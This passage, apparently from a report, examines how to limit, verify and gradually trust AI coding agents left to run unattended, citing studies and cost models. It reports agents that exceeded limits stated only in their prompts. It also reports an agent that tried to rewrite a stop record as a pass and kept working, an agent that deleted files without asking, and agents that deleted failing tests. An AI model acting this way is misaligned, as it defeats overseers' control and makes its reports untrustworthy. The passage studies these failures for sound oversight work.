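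The word "turn" means different things in these settings. For `--max-turns`, it means one round in which the model requests tools and receives the results. In a goal, it means a complete response, which can include dozens of those rounds. A limit of 20 turns could therefore stop a `--max-turns` run after a few minutes but let a goal run for hours.

The two command-line limits in Anthropic's *CLI reference* apply to a single run of Claude Code. Pocock's script starts a new run for every iteration, so a $5 budget per run and a cap of ten iterations limit the whole loop to about $50.

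Adding `--max-turns` to that script would let one long iteration end the entire loop, provided the sandbox passes errors on. Claude Code reports an error when it reaches the limit, and the script is set to quit if a command fails. Some operators will want the loop to stop there, but anyone who expects the next iteration to start has to handle the error in the script.

A limit written into a goal is the weakest kind because it depends on a model's reading of the conversation. The agent reports its progress toward the limit, and the evaluator decides whether the agent has reached it. Osmani shares a description from Anthropic in which the loop ends at the goal or at a set number of turns, which makes the number sound like a fixed limit when it is not.

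### Why running out of budget isn't success

The evaluator for a Claude Code goal can return three verdicts, none of which means "out of turns". If the condition is "all tests pass, or stop after 20 turns", the evaluator may count reaching the turn limit as meeting the condition. It could then return "met" on turn 20 with tests still failing, and Claude Code would record the goal as achieved.

A wrong label matters because something usually depends on it. A script that merges code after a success might merge unfinished work, or a later iteration might skip an unfinished task because the progress file marks it complete. The operator would also lose the information needed to choose a better cap. In the earlier illustrative model, a cap of 7 completes 40% of tasks, but a log that counted exhausted runs as successes would show 100%.

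OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation both distinguish finishing a task from reaching a limit. Codex has a separate state for a goal that has reached its budget. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents returns `success`, `error_max_turns`, `error_max_budget_usd` or another error, and provides a final text result only with `success`. It also returns a session number, so the operator can resume a run that reached its limit with a higher one.

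Even `success`, a more formal completion signal, means only that the agent finished normally. Pocock's agent would have finished normally even though it left out the internal commands.

Pocock's script exits with status zero whether it finds the completion marker or reaches the cap. It prints a message when it finds the marker but not when it reaches the cap, so another program that started when the loop ended would have to read the printed text to tell the two outcomes apart.

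The outline below adapts his loop to record Macedo's end states:

```
run the check; if it already passes, record "no work needed" and stop
repeat at most N times:
    run one iteration, with limits on time and spending
    restore the check's settings from a protected copy
    run the check
    if it passes, record "success" and stop
    if the agent has reported a blocker, record "blocked" and stop
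    if the result hasn't improved for two iterations, record "stalled" and stop
record "exhausted"
```

The script ignores the agent's claim to have finished but accepts its claim to be blocked. A false report of a blocker wastes some time, whereas a false report of success can send unfinished code to users. For this to work, the script's check for completion has to cover the whole job. For a ten-item plan, it could count how many items pass their tests.

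Macedo also suggests tracking the cost per accepted change, which is total spending divided by the number of changes that pass verification. Exhausted runs add to the spending but not to the accepted changes, so this measure quickly reveals a loop that spends money without finishing anything. In Dhruv and colleagues' experiment with CodeScribe, Claude Sonnet 5 cost more than Opus 5 by this kind of measure despite its lower token prices, at about $2.02 per translated file compared with $1.02.

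### Limits in code and limits in the prompt

Dhruv and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of limits that software enforces with limits that appear only in the prompt. In August and September 2026, they ran the same task 14 times, starting each time from the same 445 candidate files. The task was to translate parts of MCFM, a widely used program for simulating particle collisions.

Eleven of the runs used a two-agent loop that ran for up to five cycles. In each cycle, an author agent translated files and a reviewer agent checked them. Each agent's phase was a series of model calls, which the researchers call iterations. These are much smaller than an iteration of Pocock's loop.

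In eight of the runs, CodeScribe enforced the limits. It counted model calls and tool requests, allowed only certain shell commands, and protected files that the agents weren't supposed to edit. When it rejected a request, the agent received an error message and could try something else. One agent switched to a short Python command after CodeScribe blocked its first attempt to process a table.

The other three runs used a similar loop in Claude Code, where the prompt stated the rules and the agent had unrestricted shell access. Author phases in these runs often exceeded their limit, including the one that made 67 model calls when the limit was 30. No phase in CodeScribe exceeded its limit.

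CodeScribe's zero overruns mainly confirm that its counter worked, because the software made it impossible to exceed the limit. Agents with written limits often exceeded them, which is more informative, but this finding rests on only about ten author phases, since the three Claude Code runs completed ten cycles in total. None of those runs exceeded the outer cap of five cycles.

The remaining three of the 14 runs used a larger team of agents in Claude Code, which worked in parallel until they reached the human approval gate. Combining runs of the same type gives these results:

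| Limits and model | Files translated in each run | Cost per file | Minutes per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Opus 5 | 15, 14, 12 | $1.02 | 3.0 |
| Prompt, Opus 5 | 15, 13 | $1.51 | 5.4 |
| Code, Sonnet 5 | 3, 3 | $2.02 | 11.5 |
| Prompt, Sonnet 5 | 3 | $1.12 | 7.7 |
| Code, GPT-5.6 Sol | 4, 9, 10 | $1.13 | 3.7 |
| Prompt, parallel team using Opus 5, with Sonnet 5 in two runs | 13, 15, 16 | $2.47 | 5.5 |

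With Opus 5, the loop translated about as many files under either kind of limit, but the prompt-limited version cost about 50% more per file and took nearly twice as long. With Sonnet 5, the enforced version cost more. The researchers note that Sonnet's commands failed more often and that some of its extra work came from requests CodeScribe had rejected. Enforcement can waste effort if an agent doesn't adapt to the rules and keeps making requests that are rejected. However, there was only one prompt-limited Sonnet run, and it ended after a single cycle.

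These differences can't all be due to enforcement. The two versions of the loop used different agent software, and CodeScribe let the researchers control caching. It also showed the agent how much of its budget remained before each model call. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well an agent would keep to a written limit if it could see an accurate count of its usage.

A note from the first run also complicates the comparison. Claude Code had saved it in a private memory folder outside the project. In one of the two prompt-limited Opus runs, the agent read the note and skipped some awkward files, which made that run faster and cheaper. The researchers deleted the memory before the other two prompt-limited runs. They also developed CodeScribe themselves and tested only one task, so the cost figures may not apply elsewhere.

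Those weaknesses matter less for the basic point that a written limit doesn't guarantee the loop will stop. An operator who needs a limit to hold should have software keep the count.

### When the agent applies its own stop rule

Abdo and Brom studied a different kind of limit, a rule that work must stop if files change without permission. They examined nine pieces of work in seven of their own projects, including a Fortran solver, Python programs, books and the paper itself. One Claude Code agent directed the others and applied the rule.

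The check didn't stop the work in seven of the 11 flagged cases, though some of these were more serious than others. In two, the work stopped anyway because a task had failed its own test. In one, the agent deleted the unexpected files without asking, and the work then paused for the authors. In the other four, the work continued.

In one of those four, the agent recorded that it had to stop. Seconds later, it ran a script to change the record to a pass. The script altered the wrong row, so the original entry survived, but the agent still checked the next block within four minutes, without any message from the authors. The authors had ordered the change that triggered the rule, so the agent may have had a reasonable case for continuing. But the rule didn't allow it to continue on its own judgment, and a successful edit would have removed the evidence that the rule had applied.

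The same workflow called for one review of each document, followed by fixes and a handover to the user. In the three projects with transcripts, 51 of the 82 reviews were extra ones that the agent decided to run itself. Thirty of these followed a report that had found nothing serious enough to block the work, and those 30 used about half of the tokens spent on reviewing. Six of the 30 reported a blocking problem in the revised document, so the extra reviews weren't all wasted.

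This study is also small, and it had no comparison group in which software enforced the rules. The authors designed the workflow and were its only users. Claude Code did much of the analysis, using logs it had written. The 11 flagged cases are probably an undercount, because the authors found other undeclared changes that the agent had recorded as acceptable.

Strict enforcement can also cause false alarms, and people who get too many tend to switch the alarm off. Of the 11 cases, six came from a program that synchronized the files with cloud storage, and three from changes Abdo and Brom had requested or authorized during the work. A script that stopped every time would mostly have interrupted them for harmless reasons. They suggest comparing the files' contents instead of their dates and sizes, listing other programs that are expected to write to the folder, and giving users a proper way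 to approve changes during a run, but they haven't tested any of these.

Whatever enforces the stop has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. Pocock's sandbox gives the agent write access to the whole project folder, which normally holds the coverage settings, the commit checks and perhaps the loop script. Dhruv and colleagues let only people change the specification, the plan and the approvals, and the agent could write only to its own log in the folder that held them. An operator can get much of the same protection by keeping the loop script and a clean copy of the check's settings outside the sandbox.

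## Which work can be left to run, and what is gained?

Enforced limits make an unattended run safer, but they can't make a task suitable for one. To judge suitability, an operator can ask whether a machine can check the result, whether the agent's actions are reversible, whether the design is settled, how long the task is, and how much harm an error could do.

In an unattended loop, only the check can catch bad work. Macedo therefore rules out goals that depend purely on judgment, such as writing a novel worthy of a Nobel Prize, because no repeatable test could end the loop.

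Pocock supervises early architectural decisions because that code stays in the project and any shortcut in it affects everything built on top. He leaves the agent alone with lower-risk bulk work once the architecture has proved sound and the difficult parts work together. Since he also advises doing the risky tasks first, a project that follows his approach would normally start with supervised runs and move toward unattended ones.

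The cost of an error can outweigh everything else. Suppose an agent gets a task wrong 5% of the time. If a mistake deletes a branch and loses $50 of work, the expected loss is $2.50 per task. If it corrupts customer records beyond repair and costs $50,000, the expected loss is $2,500 per task, which the saved typing is unlikely to make up for.

### Three tasks compared

| | Raising test coverage | Designing a new architecture | Migrating a production database |
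|---|---|---|---|
| Can a machine check it? | Yes, if the agent can't change which files count | Only whether the code runs | Partly |
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, by deleting the branch | Easily at first, but not once other code depends on it | Perhaps only from a backup, which lacks recent changes |
| Is the design settled? | Yes | No, settling it is the task | Usually |
| How long is it? | Many short pieces | Long and hard to split | Often short to write, longer to rehearse |
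| What would an error cost? | Tests that give false confidence | Rework across the project | Lost or wrong customer data |
| Suitable mode | Unattended | Supervised | Unattended on a copy, supervised in production |

Pocock used a loop to raise the test coverage of his command-line tool from 16% to 100%. The agent wrongly excluded the internal commands, but he could easily fix this by running the loop again. He suggests similar loops for fixing linter errors one at a time and for merging duplicate code that a detection tool has found. He has also tried a loop that looks for untidy code in general, which is riskier to leave unattended because it has no clear end.

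Suppose a team faces an architectural decision, such as whether a chat application should store messages on a server or on each user's device. Both versions could pass the same tests, and the difference might show only months later, when users want to continue a conversation on a second device. An unattended agent could still help by building a throwaway prototype of each overnight, provided that a person makes the choice and discards the prototypes.

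The database migration should be divided in a similar way. Suppose a company wants to convert all its stored prices to US dollars. A script can confirm that every row has changed and that the totals add up, but it can't determine whether an old order marked "$" was in US or Canadian dollars. An agent could work unattended on a copy of the database to write and run the conversion, list the doubtful orders and practice reversing the change. A person should then supervise the live migration and keep the original prices in a separate column. If the script overwrites them, the company may have to restore a backup to undo a mistake, losing every order placed since the backup was made.

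alexop.dev's *How to do AFK Coding* divides ordinary feature work along the same lines. The developer spends about half an hour agreeing on a specification and another half hour reviewing the pull request, and agents work for roughly four hours in between. These are one practitioner's estimates, but the arrangement puts the person where a machine check is weakest.

### What METR's task lengths measure

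Task length is the test with the most data behind it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates each task by how long a human expert takes to complete it. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks and fits a curve that predicts success from the human time. An agent's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

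The time horizon measures task difficulty, but people often mistake it for how long an agent can work alone. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, for example, uses the trend in time horizons to forecast how many hours agents will be able to run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person eight hours may take an agent far less time.

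METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The trend is more certain than the length itself, according to a reanalysis of METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). Changing the assumptions moved the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the task lengths by a factor of 2.3 either way. For a 40-hour week, that would mean a range of about 17 to 92 hours.

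Even an exact figure would be a poor guide to unattended work, because it describes tasks that the agent fails half the time. The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026 show how quickly the length shrinks when the operator wants better odds. Its 50% horizon was 14 hours 30 minutes, while its 80% horizon was 1 hour 3 minutes. A logistic curve through those two points is

*p = 1 / (1 + (t / 14.5)^0.53)*

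where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the number of hours a human expert would need:

| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
| 8 hours | 58% |
| 14.5 hours | 50% |

For 90% success, the same curve gives a task length of only about 14 minutes. These numbers are rough. METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March, and Cotra, who works there, gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. An operator who can tolerate only one failure in a hundred therefore has no measured task length to rely on.

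The chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the loop again would help only with the mixed group.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, and software can score the results. Real work is messier, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and when someone judges their work as a whole than when software scores it. The people METR timed were new to each task, so a developer who knows the code might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

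Companies' own records suggest that the gap is large. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) summarizes figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on agents inside the company. The agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. The curve for Opus 4.6 predicts about 70% for a three-hour benchmark task, even though OpenAI's figure was published nine months later. Results also varied greatly with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

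*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), by the writer Ramez Naam, compares such records with forecasts based on METR's benchmark. It puts the best models' expected 80% horizon in September at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply that OpenAI's agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about 9. The ratios are less certain than the internal figures because Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from another index of AI capability. Some of the real tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam addresses. But an operator's backlog will contain impossible tasks too, so the internal figures are the better guide to unattended work.

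Agents do worst where nobody can write a test for the result. For the November update, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Work that depends on judgment is therefore unsuitable for an unattended loop, because the agent is more likely to do it badly and the loop is less likely to detect the errors.

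### How small to make the tasks

Pocock keeps the items in a plan small when nobody will be watching, because he wants the agent "on top form". One of his examples is changing a single function's parameters and confirming that the tests and type checks still pass. Small items fill less of the context window, and the agent gets test results sooner. They also slow the whole job, but he points out that speed matters less when the operator is away. In supervised runs, he allows slightly larger items so that he can see progress faster.

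Tasks can be too small, since each new agent has to explore the code again. Pocock wouldn't have an agent rename one variable per iteration in a large refactor.

alexop.dev measures tasks in story points, a rough unit of effort that software teams use in planning. Tickets of one to three points fit in a single session with Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. At five points or more, the context window fills up, the agent skips the cleanup, and it sometimes deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug. The remedy is to cut a large ticket into "vertical slices", each a thin piece of working behavior with its own interface, server code and test. For a hotel booking form, the slices are guest details, room selection, payment, and navigation between the steps. If an agent built the whole interface first and the server code second, nothing would work until both were finished.

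The hotel example doesn't fully follow its own rule, because the navigation slice connects the other three but the accompanying script starts agents on all four at once. Someone would have to run the navigation slice last or define in advance how the steps fit together.

Splitting a task raises the chance of finishing it only if the loop checks each piece. With the Opus 4.6 figures, a four-hour task has a 66% chance of success. If it splits into four one-hour pieces with an 80% chance each, the chance that all four succeed at the first attempt is 0.8^4, or 41%. But if a test catches each failure and the agent gets one more try, the chance rises to 96% for each piece and 85% for the whole job. Real retries would help less, because some failures would repeat.

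Splitting work into pieces shorter than half an hour may also gain little. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty hardly rises as the time a human needs goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Cutting a five-hour task into half-hour pieces should therefore improve an agent's odds of success much more than cutting a half-hour task into three-minute pieces. Very small tasks may still be easier to review.

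Some long tasks can't be split into shorter ones. METR's example is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. By contrast, METR counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of the bulk work that Pocock leaves unattended is like the math problems. Writing tests for 500 files could take a loop all night, but no single piece is long.

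### Reported gains

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), by Jarred Sumner, the creator of the JavaScript toolkit Bun, is one of the best-known accounts of a large agent-written project. It describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. A port suits an agent well because the old program shows what the new one should do, and the developer can compare their behavior. Because the engineer supervised throughout, the project shows what one person can do with agents but is little evidence of what agents can do unattended.

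The well-documented runs with little supervision are smaller. Pocock reports coverage before and after his loop ran, and what the loop got wrong. Dhruv and colleagues give fuller records of their physics-code translations, which cost about a dollar per file in the cheapest setup, but these come from a controlled test of one task. Companies' accounts tend to leave out the failures. Anthropic reports that its customer Nuro has agents work overnight to improve evaluation scores and return finished pull requests by morning, but doesn't say how many of those Nuro accepts.

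Larger numbers come with even less detail. Lulla and colleagues traced two of the boldest claims to a Stripe engineer, who said in a podcast that the company's internal agents produce about 1,300 pull requests a week, and to Osmani, who reported that Mozilla used a loop to produce 423 security fixes for Firefox in a month. They know of no published study or dataset that supports either number. They also reviewed practitioners' writing and found no systematic evidence of the claimed benefits of loops.

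Anthropic also reports that, among companies on its Team and Enterprise plans that adopted automatic approval, people who use it "ship about 25% more PRs" (pull requests). That doesn't show that automatic approval caused the difference, since developers who were already productive, or who had more routine work, may have been the first to turn it on. Anthropic doesn't describe a control group or say whether the same people shipped fewer pull requests beforehand. The count also doesn't measure the size or quality of the changes, and splitting the same work into more pull requests would raise it. A company could test the effect better by turning automatic approval on for randomly chosen teams and counting the changes that pass review.

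Usage data from Jellyfish Research, whose parent company sells software for measuring engineering teams, has similar problems. The data covers Claude Code sessions, divided into turns, each a stretch of agent work between human inputs. The longest 0.1% of turns produced about 11 times as many merged pull requests per turn as the shortest 90%. But these turns were far longer, so the figure doesn't show that an agent gets more done per hour. Some of that time was also idle. One agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

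Jellyfish Research found that long turns added about 11,800 net lines of code on average when a person was active for 30% of the time or less, compared with about 1,000 when a person was active for more than half. It didn't measure the quality of the code, and people may step in more when the work is difficult or going badly.

There is still little controlled evidence. Lulla and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with early-2025 AI tools but believed they were faster. Today's agents are much better, but the result is good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a newer randomized pilot in which people had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those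 with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't show what anyone gains by letting an agent run unattended.

Lulla and colleagues have designed an experiment that comes closer. They will run agents with and without an explicit goal, and with and without automated code analysis. In some runs a simulated developer will answer the agent's questions, and in others a rule will accept every proposal. Comparing these two conditions should show whether a developer's answers improve the result, although the simulated developer will be a language model.

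### Cost per accepted change

Until better studies exist, operators can measure the gain on their own work with Macedo's cost per accepted change. For comparing supervised and unattended runs, the spending should include the developer's time, and a change should count only once a person has accepted it:

*cost per accepted change = (model charges + cost of people's time) / accepted changes*

Suppose a developer whose time costs $100 an hour has 20 small changes to make. In supervised runs, each change takes 20 minutes of watching and reviewing and $3 in model charges, and 18 are acceptable. In an unattended run, the developer spends an hour preparing the loop and 10 minutes reviewing each result. The model charges double because the agent keeps retrying when it is stuck, and only 12 changes are acceptable. These numbers are illustrative.

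| | Supervised | Unattended |
|---|---|---|
| Model charges | $60 | $120 |
| Developer's time | 400 minutes, $667 | 260 minutes, $433 |
| Total cost | $727 | $553 |
| Accepted changes | 18 | 12 |
| Cost per accepted change | $40 | $46 |

The unattended run costs $174 less in total than the supervised run but $6 more per accepted change. Both take about 22 minutes of the developer's time per accepted change. The unattended run would be cheaper per accepted change if the developer could accept at least 14 of its 20 changes.

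Faster reviews would save more money than cheaper tokens. Halving the review time cuts the unattended cost to $32, while halving the model charges cuts it to $41. Small tasks with good automated checks can therefore save money even if they use more tokens, as long as the developer doesn't rush the reviews and accept bad code.

The total should also include rare accidents. If one unattended batch in a hundred did $10,000 of damage, that would add $100 to the expected cost of each batch, or about $8 per accepted change. A change that someone has to reverse a week later should be subtracted from the number of accepted changes. The comparison works only between similar changes, because an operator could halve the apparent cost per change by splitting every change in two.

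## How do operators build trust before stepping back?

A loop can fail on a suitable task because its prompt is untested. Pocock therefore starts by running single iterations, watching each one and refining the prompt as he goes. Once he trusts the prompt, he lets the loop run unattended and reviews the commits when he returns.

He compares the watched stage to pair programming, in which two developers work together on the same code. The developer sees how the agent interprets the instructions and can easily correct them. If the agent starts a second feature after finishing its own, or weakens a test to make it pass, a developer who is watching loses one iteration and adds a line to the prompt. An unattended agent could repeat the mistake 30 times before anyone noticed.

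A better prompt can't fix every problem. Pocock warns that when instructions conflict with the code already in the repository, agents usually follow the code. A prompt can forbid `any`, which turns off type checking for a value in TypeScript, but an agent that finds `any` throughout the project will keep using it. A developer who notices this in the first iteration can clean up the code before starting a loop that might add dozens of commits in a few hours.

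Pocock doesn't say how many good iterations it takes to trust a prompt, or whether to go straight from watching one iteration to leaving the agent running overnight.

### Raising autonomy in stages

Cobus Greyling maintains *loop-engineering*, a public collection of loop designs with four readiness levels. According to Lulla and colleagues, a loop is only a written plan at L0, only reports at L1, makes small fixes with a person's help at L2, and runs unattended at L3.

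Greyling's site recommends starting with a daily triage loop. For the first week, the agent reports on failing tests, open issues and recent commits but fixes nothing. The operator can compare the report with their own judgment, and a wrong report wastes only a few minutes. But this tests only part of the job, since an agent can identify the right bug and still fix it badly.

In his introduction to the collection, Greyling allows L3 only after the verifier, the part of the loop that checks the agent's work, "has been right for a week". His scoring tool also requires cost tracking, evidence of recent runs and a file that records the loop's state. A state file that nobody has updated for 30 days doesn't count.

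Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, chooses a level for each task instead of promoting a whole loop to a higher level. At level 0 the agent only makes suggestions, and at level 1 it asks before doing anything consequential. At level 2 it handles a limited task while the developer stays nearby, and at level 3 it works until it meets a measurable condition. Levels 4 and 5 involve running several agents at once, which Osmani treats as a separate skill. He advises raising one agent's independence and the number of agents one at a time. This makes failures easier to diagnose, because a single agent that drifts off its task needs a different remedy from two agents that edit the same file.

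Lulla and colleagues summarize Osmani's rule as saying that a team should raise an agent's autonomy only as far as the team can verify the results at acceptable cost. By this rule, an agent could have more freedom to restructure a payment system with strong tests and changes that are easy to reverse than to write documentation that nobody can check against a reliable source.

Review time can limit how long an agent should run unattended, even if the agent is very reliable. If an overnight loop produces 20 commits and each takes ten minutes to review, the operator needs more than three hours the next morning. Someone with only one hour can review six, so a cap of six iterations makes more sense than 20.

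*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. It treats autonomy as a choice developers make separately from the agent's capability. A team can therefore switch to a better model and still approve each step until it has evidence of how that model behaves on the team's code.

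None of these schemes comes from an experiment that compared ways of building trust, and few teams seem to follow one openly. Lulla and colleagues inspected 256 repositories and found none that declared an autonomy level for its loops. Claude labeled 101 of the repositories as having a spending or turn limit and 76 as having a verifier.

### What users do as they gain experience

The largest study of how people change their supervision is *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) by Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. The researchers used a privacy-preserving tool to analyze millions of interactions. In interactive Claude Code sessions, they measured how long each turn lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Claude classified the sessions because the researchers couldn't read them directly.

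Among users with fewer than 50 sessions, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval, meaning the user approved nothing by hand. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic explains that new users check actions beforehand, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which fits both increases. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* says experienced users don't intervene "much more often", which is also fair, since they still left about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more corrections from anyone.

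The agent also stopped by itself to ask for clarification, and did so more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic compared a sample of 500,000 interruptions with 500,000 completed turns and found these common reasons:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or a correction | 32% |
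| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

An operator can use the questions an agent asks during supervised runs to prepare for an unattended one, where nobody will answer them. If the agent asks which of two libraries to use, the operator can put the answer in the prompt. If it asks for a credential, the operator can supply a limited one or remove the task that needs it from the plan. Anthropic warns that the agent doesn't necessarily stop at the right moments, so a run without questions doesn't prove that the instructions were clear.

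The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. From mid-January it fell to about 42 minutes. Anthropic suggests that it fell partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

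The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users gradually gained trust. Jellyfish Research found a different pattern in its later data on Claude Code. The same percentile stayed between about 70 and 100 minutes with Opus 4.6, rose above 150 minutes soon after people began using Opus 4.7, and settled near 90 by late April. This pattern suggests that people test the limits of a new model before settling into a routine. These times include waiting, so they don't show how much work the agent did.

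### Why common practice isn't proof of safety

Anthropic concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Data from its own employees provides some support. From August to December 2025, the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But Claude judged how hard the tasks were and whether they succeeded, and both trends could just reflect better models.

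The study's other evidence for an overhang is weaker. It compares the 42-minute turns with METR's 50% time horizon for Opus 4.5, which is nearly five hours, but Anthropic acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable. A 50% horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time, so an operator who needs nine successes in ten could have good reason to keep runs short.

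The rise in automatic approval doesn't show that automatic approval was safe, because the study didn't compare the damage with and without it. Users may have stopped checking because they had come to trust the agent, or because they were tired of the prompts.

It may not even show that individual users changed. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always approve automatically and the other 80 never do. If all 20 keep using the agent but only 30 of the other 80 do, the share who approve automatically rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their habits. People who had a bad experience may also have stopped using the agent, in which case the experienced group would leave out many of the failures.

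The experienced group also used the agent unusually often. The approval data covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February, so anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. Their habits may not suit a developer who uses an agent twice a week.

Knowledge of the task may matter more than time spent with the tool. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. The agent typically took 12 actions per prompt from someone who seemed to be an expert in the task, compared with five for a novice. Novices succeeded, with hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28% to 33% for people rated intermediate or above. The comparison adjusted for the kind and value of the work. However, Claude rated both expertise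 and success from the same transcripts, so a user may look more expert because the session went well.

If the result holds, an operator should be slower to leave an agent alone in an unfamiliar part of the code, even after running many loops elsewhere. But both Anthropic studies describe interactive sessions, and the second excludes non-interactive use, which Anthropic says is a substantial share of activity. Neither can show how people decide to leave a loop running overnight, or how well those decisions turn out.

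### How much a clean record proves

An operator's own results are better evidence, but a short record without failures proves less than it seems to. Suppose each run has the same chance *p* of failing, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still consistent with a clean record at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

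*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

After 20 clean runs, the 95% upper bound on a loop's failure rate is 13.9%. A loop that fails one run in seven would still complete 20 clean runs in a row about 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs approximates the bound, giving 15% here.

A run can be one iteration or a whole loop, as long as the operator counts the same thing throughout. The last column of this table treats each run as one iteration and shows how likely a 30-iteration loop would be to include at least one failure at the highest rate:

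| Clean iterations so far | Highest failure rate still consistent with them | Chance of a failure in the next 30 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | almost 100% |
| 20 | 14% | 99% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 78% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 59% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 9% |

An operator needs about 300 iterations without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1%, or about 470 if there is one failure. Even then, the chance of a failure during a 30-iteration night could still be as high as about one in four.

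These are upper limits, not best guesses. An operator who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely would, after 20 clean iterations, put the chance of the next one failing at 1 in 22, or 4.5%. An operator with good evidence from similar loops could reasonably start out more optimistic. The upper limit matters more when a failure would do serious damage.

The formula also shows why a week is an awkward unit for Greyling's rule. A daily loop runs seven times in a week, and seven clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 35%. A loop that starts every 15 minutes runs 672 times, which lowers that limit to 0.4% if they are all clean. But many of those runs would find nothing to do, so they give little evidence of how the agent would handle real work. The operator should count only the runs in which the verifier had something to check.

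Osmani suggests reviewing the last ten agent tasks and asking whether each had the right level of autonomy. This is a good way to find tasks that needed closer supervision or led to a lot of rework. But even if all ten went well, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

A record is also only as reliable as the review behind it. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed only 39% of the hidden defects. If an operator noticed failures at that rate, 20 apparently clean runs would be consistent with a true failure rate of about 35%, not 14%. Osmani calls one cause of missed failures "summary substitution", in which people accept the agent's summary instead of checking the changes and test results.

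Watched runs can also make an agent look better than it is. If the developer interrupts to correct the agent and the iteration then succeeds, it should be recorded as a failure, because nobody would have made that correction in an unattended overnight run.

Restarting the count of successful iterations after a failure makes sense only if the operator has fixed the cause. Otherwise, the earlier failures are still evidence of how often the loop fails. Suppose a loop fails one iteration in ten, and the operator restarts the count after each failure until ten in a row succeed. That takes only about 19 iterations on average, so the operator will probably see ten successes in a row soon, even though the loop hasn't improved.

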